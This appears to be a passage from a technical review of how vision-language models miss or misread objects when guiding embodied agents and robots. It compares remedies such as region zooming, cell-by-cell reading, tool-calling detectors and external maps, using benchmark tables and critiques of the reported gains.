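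Most remedies are less clean because they give the model another look at the image and a lot of extra computation at the same time, so the control experiments are usually better evidence about causes than the headline gains. PRISM's questions and the narrow perceiver role in Blocksworld changed what the VLM had to report, while most of the other remedies change what it looks at.

### Zooming in and dimming the rest

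Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dive into the Scene*, present SceneDiver, a procedure that makes a VLM examine a scene piece by piece before it acts:

1. A separate model turns the image into a scene graph that includes each object's position.
2. The VLM reads the graph as text and picks out regions that might matter for the task.
3. The VLM zooms in on each region in turn. It can confirm an object, discard the region, zoom in further or search nearby.
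4. Software dims and blurs everything outside the confirmed regions.
5. The VLM chooses an action from the altered image.

For step 4, each pixel gets a score s, which is 1 inside a confirmed region and 0 outside. The software then computes

dimmed = image × (β + (1 − β)s)

output = s × dimmed + (1 − s) × blur(dimmed)

Confirmed regions stay unchanged. Everything else becomes blurry and dims to a fraction β of its brightness, but never goes completely black, so the VLM still receives some information about the surroundings.

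In one example, a robot arm has to fit bricks onto a board, and the scene contains several green pieces. Zooming in shows that the piece in the gripper has the right shape but the wrong orientation, so the cradle for turning pieces is relevant too. A goal-aware prompt would have helped little, because the agent couldn't tell from the goal alone that the cradle mattered. It first had to notice the piece's orientation.

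The brick task includes a decoy board and decoy pieces. Xiao and colleagues ran 30 scenes with five random seeds and found these success rates:

| Model | Image alone | With SceneDiver |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 46.7% |

The reported gain is 10% to 15%, but only the two Qwen models gained 10 percentage points or more. Gemini gained eight points, which is between two and three more scenes out of 30. The reported standard errors are below two points, but they measure variation between seeds. If every seed used the same scenes, a different set of 30 could change the results by much more.

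For navigation, they adapted the test from EMBODIEDBENCH by choosing targets that were smaller, farther away and easier to confuse with other objects. They also tested versions of SceneDiver with parts removed. The averages below cover six VLMs and four kinds of instruction.

| What the VLM works from | Average success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 40.6% | 68.0% |
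| Image and scene graph as text | 42.1% | 68.7% |
| Direct focus on a target predicted from the graph | 43.8% | 70.7% |
| Regions chosen step by step, without close checks | 44.7% | 72.7% |
| Full SceneDiver | 48.9% | 74.7% |

The list of objects added only 1.5 points, about as little as the correct list did in the SCOPER tests. Half the total gain came only when the VLM checked each region up close. Extended thinking raised Gemini to 70.0% on simple instructions, a gain less than half as large as SceneDiver's. This fits the finding in *Humanity's First Exam* that extra reasoning does little for vision.

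SceneDiver only darkens and blurs parts of the image, which by the data processing inequality cannot add information, so the improvement must come from making existing information easier to use. Some of that information may never have reached the VLM in its first look, if the phone was too small to recognise without a close-up. In that case, the dimming uses the result of the close-up to show the VLM where to look.

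### Missed targets and failed episodes

The same study has some of the most direct measurements of omission. On the original navigation task, without SceneDiver, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed objects that were present in 46.6% of samples and reported nonexistent ones in 2.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 23.8% and 4.6%. Both models missed objects far more often than they invented them, although Xiao and colleagues describe the problem mainly as hallucination. Qwen missed the target itself in 41.7% of samples and Gemini in 22.6%.

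On the harder version of the task, Qwen missed the target in 60.0% of samples, 18 points more than on the easier one, but its average success rate stayed at about 31%. The two versions use different scenes and targets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but if missed targets caused most of the failures, we would expect success to fall. An agent that overlooks a pot from across the room may spot it a few steps later, and one that sees the pot may still stop too far away. However, SceneDiver's gain for Qwen was larger on the harder version (7.5 points, compared with about 4), as we would expect if it improves perception. Xiao and colleagues don't report miss rates with SceneDiver running, so we can't tell how many omissions it repaired.

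To test how the search handles an incomplete scene graph, they deleted between 10% and 50% of the objects from the graphs of 500 scenes. The close-up search recovered more than 96% of the deleted objects at every level. But the graph generator had already detected all of these objects, so each was visible enough for at least one model to find. A phone that the generator never detected would be harder to find. The generator had also trained on labelled simulator scenes, and it might miss more objects in an unfamiliar home.

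### Reading one cell at a time

Jian and colleagues' tests separate looking from planning more cleanly. Their system for thinking with patterns gives the VLM a planner that always succeeds if the facts are right. The VLM supplies those facts for three kinds of puzzle: crossing a frozen lake with holes by the shortest path (FrozenLake), collecting resources on a large map (Crafter), and solving a Rubik's cube (CubeBench). The system crops the image to a single map cell or cube sticker, has the VLM name it, and repeats this until a checker finds enough facts for a plan.

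Jian and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. In one, the VLM transcribed the whole image at once, and in the other it used its own image tools. Several current models can crop and zoom while they reason, typically by writing and running code, and OpenAI calls this "thinking with images".

| Puzzle and model | Whole image at once | Model's own image tools | One piece at a time, with patterns |
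|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Crafter, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Crafter, Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CubeBench, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| CubeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| CubeBench, Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These models could identify every piece they looked at separately but failed when they had to take in everything at once, so the failure didn't come from an inability to recognise the pieces. A crop removes the surrounding clutter and may also enlarge the piece, and the experiment doesn't separate those two effects. Qwen's transcription of the whole Crafter map had an accuracy of 0%, which may mean that it failed to produce a usable map rather than misread every cell.

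Built-in zooming helped most with the cube, which has only 54 stickers. It didn't improve GPT-5.4's transcription on Crafter. It also didn't help GPT-5.4 or Gemini in FrozenLake, where both already solved at least 85% of the puzzles from the whole image. The comparison between the built-in tools and the full system is uneven, because Jian and colleagues gave their system the position of every cell and a search procedure suited to each puzzle, while the built-in tools had no such guidance. The results suggest that a model with a zoom tool also needs a way to decide where to zoom and when to stop. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may be better at this, but the study doesn't include them.

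Looking at one cell at a time is expensive. With GPT-5.4, a Crafter puzzle took more than 1,200 separate looks. To reduce the number, Jian and colleagues had the VLM propose regularities from puzzles it had already solved, such as which kinds of tile tend to appear together. The system hides some known cells, tests how well each pattern predicts them, and gives better predictors a larger weight. Its estimate for an unseen cell is the weighted average of the predictions of all patterns that apply there:

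p(value) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ(value) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of pattern i and qᵢ is its prediction. If a pattern with weight 3 predicts water and one with weight 1 predicts grass, the estimate for water is about 75%. When an estimate is high enough, the system can fill in the cell without looking. Or it can use the estimates only to decide where to look next, for instance by checking the most likely places for iron first.

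With GPT-5.4, patterns cut total token use by 37% in Crafter and about 6% on the cube, and the agent still solved every puzzle. In FrozenLake, they cut token use by 41%, but success fell from 100% to 90.8% because the system sometimes filled in a cell wrongly. It was correct about every cell it looked at, but had in effect begun to hallucinate others.

In a home, filling in likely facts could bring back the original problem. Most chairs don't have a phone on them, so a system that assumes the usual contents of a chair will leave out the phone when there is one. Using patterns to order the search is safer, because the agent still has to look before it treats anything as a fact. For real environments, Jian and colleagues likewise propose filling in highly regular structures and using patterns to order the search for everything less certain.

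### Tools that supply positions

Qi and colleagues traced most of GPT-4o's errors to perception, then built BEAR-Agent, which lets a VLM call other vision models by writing Python code. Its tools detect and outline objects, estimate depth, extend the line of a movement, and keep a scene graph and a notebook of events. With these tools, GPT-5's score on the BEAR benchmark rose by 9.12 points from 52.2%.

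The largest gains came in pointing, drawing boxes and predicting the path of a movement. These tasks need exact positions, which the detector and the drawing tools supply. The gains therefore support the view that GPT-5 had trouble turning what it saw into a location. They are weaker evidence about whether it overlooks objects, because asking where to find the tap already tells the model to look for one. The agent also gets background knowledge, such as which way a handle turns, so better perception may not account for the whole improvement.

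In a simulated table-top test, adding the agent to a GPT-4V system that picks grasping points improved performance by 20.17% on average.

A specialist detector can also be worse than the VLM it is meant to help. *From Grounding to Manipulation* (Sui, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested object recognition on cluttered tables. Two versions of GroundingDINO, the detector that BEAR-Agent uses, were 37% and 41% accurate, compared with 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The detector kept labelling a screwdriver as a marker, for example. A VLM that trusts such a tool could end up wrong about an object it had already recognised.

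### Better maps that didn't always help

*Denser Input, Worse Agent* examines why VLMs are worse than text-only LLMs at exploring and reasoning about a space, even though an image contains more information than the matching text. The paper identifies two causes. VLMs have particular trouble perceiving which way objects are facing, and both kinds of model gradually lose track of the layout at similar rates. As a remedy, the researchers added separate perception agents and an external map of the environment.

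The maps got better for all three frontier models tested, but task accuracy improved only for models above a certain level of ability. Otherwise it stayed the same or fell. Three models are too few to say much about where such a threshold lies. The paper attributes the difference to coverage, the share of the objects in the environment that the agent had placed on its map, which depended on how it explored. When an agent missed objects because it hadn't explored far enough, the missing details had never appeared in its camera images. For example, an accurate map of the kitchen doesn't help if the phone is in a bedroom the agent never entered.

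Extra information can make a model's answers worse even when it is correct and complete. *ViSRA* (2026) describes a model that answered a spatial question correctly from a video, then got it wrong when it was also given a correct map of the scene. This is a single example, but *When More Is Less* (2026) tested three families of VLMs and found that adding spatial information didn't reliably improve their reasoning. *Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes some reasoning failures to redundant 3D information, and uses one agent to collect only the facts needed to answer the question.

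These results count against the simplest remedy for omissions, reporting everything. They agree with PRISM's Room-to-Room results, where merging the answers into the description helped far more than appending them.

### Taking out the text

If visual details are lost because a description can't include everything, a system that never turns the image into words should do better. *P3Nav* uses a single network that passes vectors between perception, prediction and planning. The paper also tests a modular version. For that version, the researchers trained the parts separately and converted their outputs back into vectors for the planner.

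The single network scored slightly higher than the modular version on both tests. On REVERIE, where the agent has to find a distant object, it scored 36.78 for success and path efficiency, against 36.29 for the modular version and 36.02 for a baseline without the extra perception and prediction. On RxR-CE, which tests following directions, the score combines success with how closely the agent kept to the intended route. The single network scored 48.04, the modular version 47.90 and the baseline 45.99. Nearly all of the improvement on RxR-CE therefore came from adding the extra perception and prediction. On REVERIE, most of the improvement came from joining the parts in one network, but the whole improvement was less than a point. Neither version used prose, so the comparison doesn't measure what captions lose.

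In *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), spatial reasoning was the weakest of six abilities, or tied for weakest, in 8 of 12 VLAs. The VLAs averaged 16.0% on it even under conditions like those in training. Sui and colleagues found that two VLAs did much worse when extra objects lay on the table, and that performance dropped sharply from simulation to real robots.

Xiao and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained a small add-on that helps a VLA focus on the regions SceneDiver would have picked. It raised success rates in all 20 test settings, by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and added less than 3% to the time per action. A VLA uses no description that could leave out the relevant object, yet it still benefited from help with where to look. Better focus may not explain all of the gains, however, because the largest, from 19.9% to 29.5%, came when the robot arm started in an unfamiliar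 position, which adds no clutter to the scene.

A planner does clearly worse when text is all it has. In one system that Sui and colleagues tested, an LLM reads the instruction, guesses which object it refers to, runs the detector and chooses among the resulting boxes without seeing the image. Given "I need a tool to tighten the screws", it had trouble selecting a screwdriver, while VLMs that received the picture did well. The study doesn't settle whether VLAs are better than such pipelines, because it tested the pipeline and the VLMs on understanding instructions but the VLAs on handling objects.

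Putting an image into words can also help a model reason about it. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) found that VLMs reasoned better from their own captions than directly from the images. The paper concludes that the models often have the visual information but fail to use it when reasoning. In SCOPER, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra did far worse with its own captions than with images, possibly because the household tasks depend on more details than a caption can hold.

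### Tests on physical robots

In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let a VLM control a robot arm directly through a small set of named actions. At each step, the VLM receives a new view of the workspace and a new close-up from a camera on the robot's wrist. It picks an action, such as moving in one direction or closing the gripper, and software turns the choice into a movement, usually of 2 or 4 centimetres. The ten main tasks involved putting a block, banana, tennis ball, teddy bear or chess piece on a plate or in a bowl.

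| System | Ten tasks, 100 attempts | With distracting objects, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no robot training | 89% | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | 86% | 19 |
| RATS, a model that writes control programs | 57% | 13 |
| π0.5, a VLA | 39% | 10 |
| GR00T, a VLA | 35% | 8 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model and the two VLAs learned from the same demonstrations. Chen and colleagues froze Qwen's image encoder and connector and trained only its language model. It still picked up and placed a chess piece, which was not in its training, in 18 of 20 attempts. The encoder must already have preserved enough detail for this task, as EMMA's had in ALFWorld. The VLAs build on other pretrained models, so the choice of named actions may not explain the whole gap.

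In a separate test of placing a chess piece, most errors occurred in the fine detail of grasping and placing rather than in planning, and drawing a box around the target helped. Marking the handle in the image raised success at grasping objects by the handle from 40% to 85%, though the same marker did little for ordinary tasks. More thinking reduced the number of steps but barely improved success. These results suggest that the VLM usually recognised the right object but had trouble with exactly where to act on it.

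Other parts of the system also affected success. On the five tasks with a plate, Gemini succeeded 96% of the time. Without a list of subtasks, it often dragged objects towards the plate instead of lifting them, and success fell to 60%. Without a routine for detecting an empty grasp and retrying, success fell to 72%. When a block was under one of three cups, letting the agent postpone decisions until it had looked raised success from 35% to 85%. As in *Denser Input, Worse Agent*, the improvement came from exploring, not from a better description of the current image.

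Other robot tests are smaller. P3Nav's test is a single demonstration with no success rate. With BEAR-Agent, a robot arm's success at locating objects to pick up rose by 23.4% across 30 attempts. If that means percentage points, the gain is seven more successes, which is less than twice its standard error.

*RoboVista* (Xie, Chen and colleagues) tested whether a model's accuracy on questions about images predicts how well it can guide a robot. In one test, a VLM estimated the distance between two grippers and planned movements to bring them together. Models that scored higher on the benchmark's 474 questions ended with smaller position errors (the correlation between score and error was −0.78). In a second test, three VLMs advised a human operator tying a surgical knot with a robot. Without human intervention, all three completed only 2 of the 16 stages and failed at a question about where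 to grasp. With up to three interventions, the best model reached stage 15 and the other two reached stage 9.

They also used their benchmark to test step-by-step reasoning as a remedy. Reasoning lowered accuracy on perception questions for all 11 models they compared and raised accuracy on planning questions for six of them. If the models had perceived the scene correctly and only drawn the wrong conclusions, reasoning should have helped with both kinds of question.

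None of these robot studies measures how often a VLM leaves out something clearly visible when it describes a scene without knowing the robot's goal. In the main Show-Harness tasks, the instruction names the object. Xie and colleagues come closest, because most of their pictures come from real robots and they count identification errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misidentified an object, its state or its location on 30.2% of questions, and a much larger Qwen3 model did so on 20.3%. But each question indicates what to look for, and a VLM prompted only to describe the scene lacks that help.

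Researchers could measure omissions in real homes with equipment they already have. People would list the objects they can see in images from a robot's camera, and a VLM would describe the same images without the robot's goal in its prompt. The robot would then attempt tasks that depend on objects the VLM left out, once with the original description and once with those objects added.
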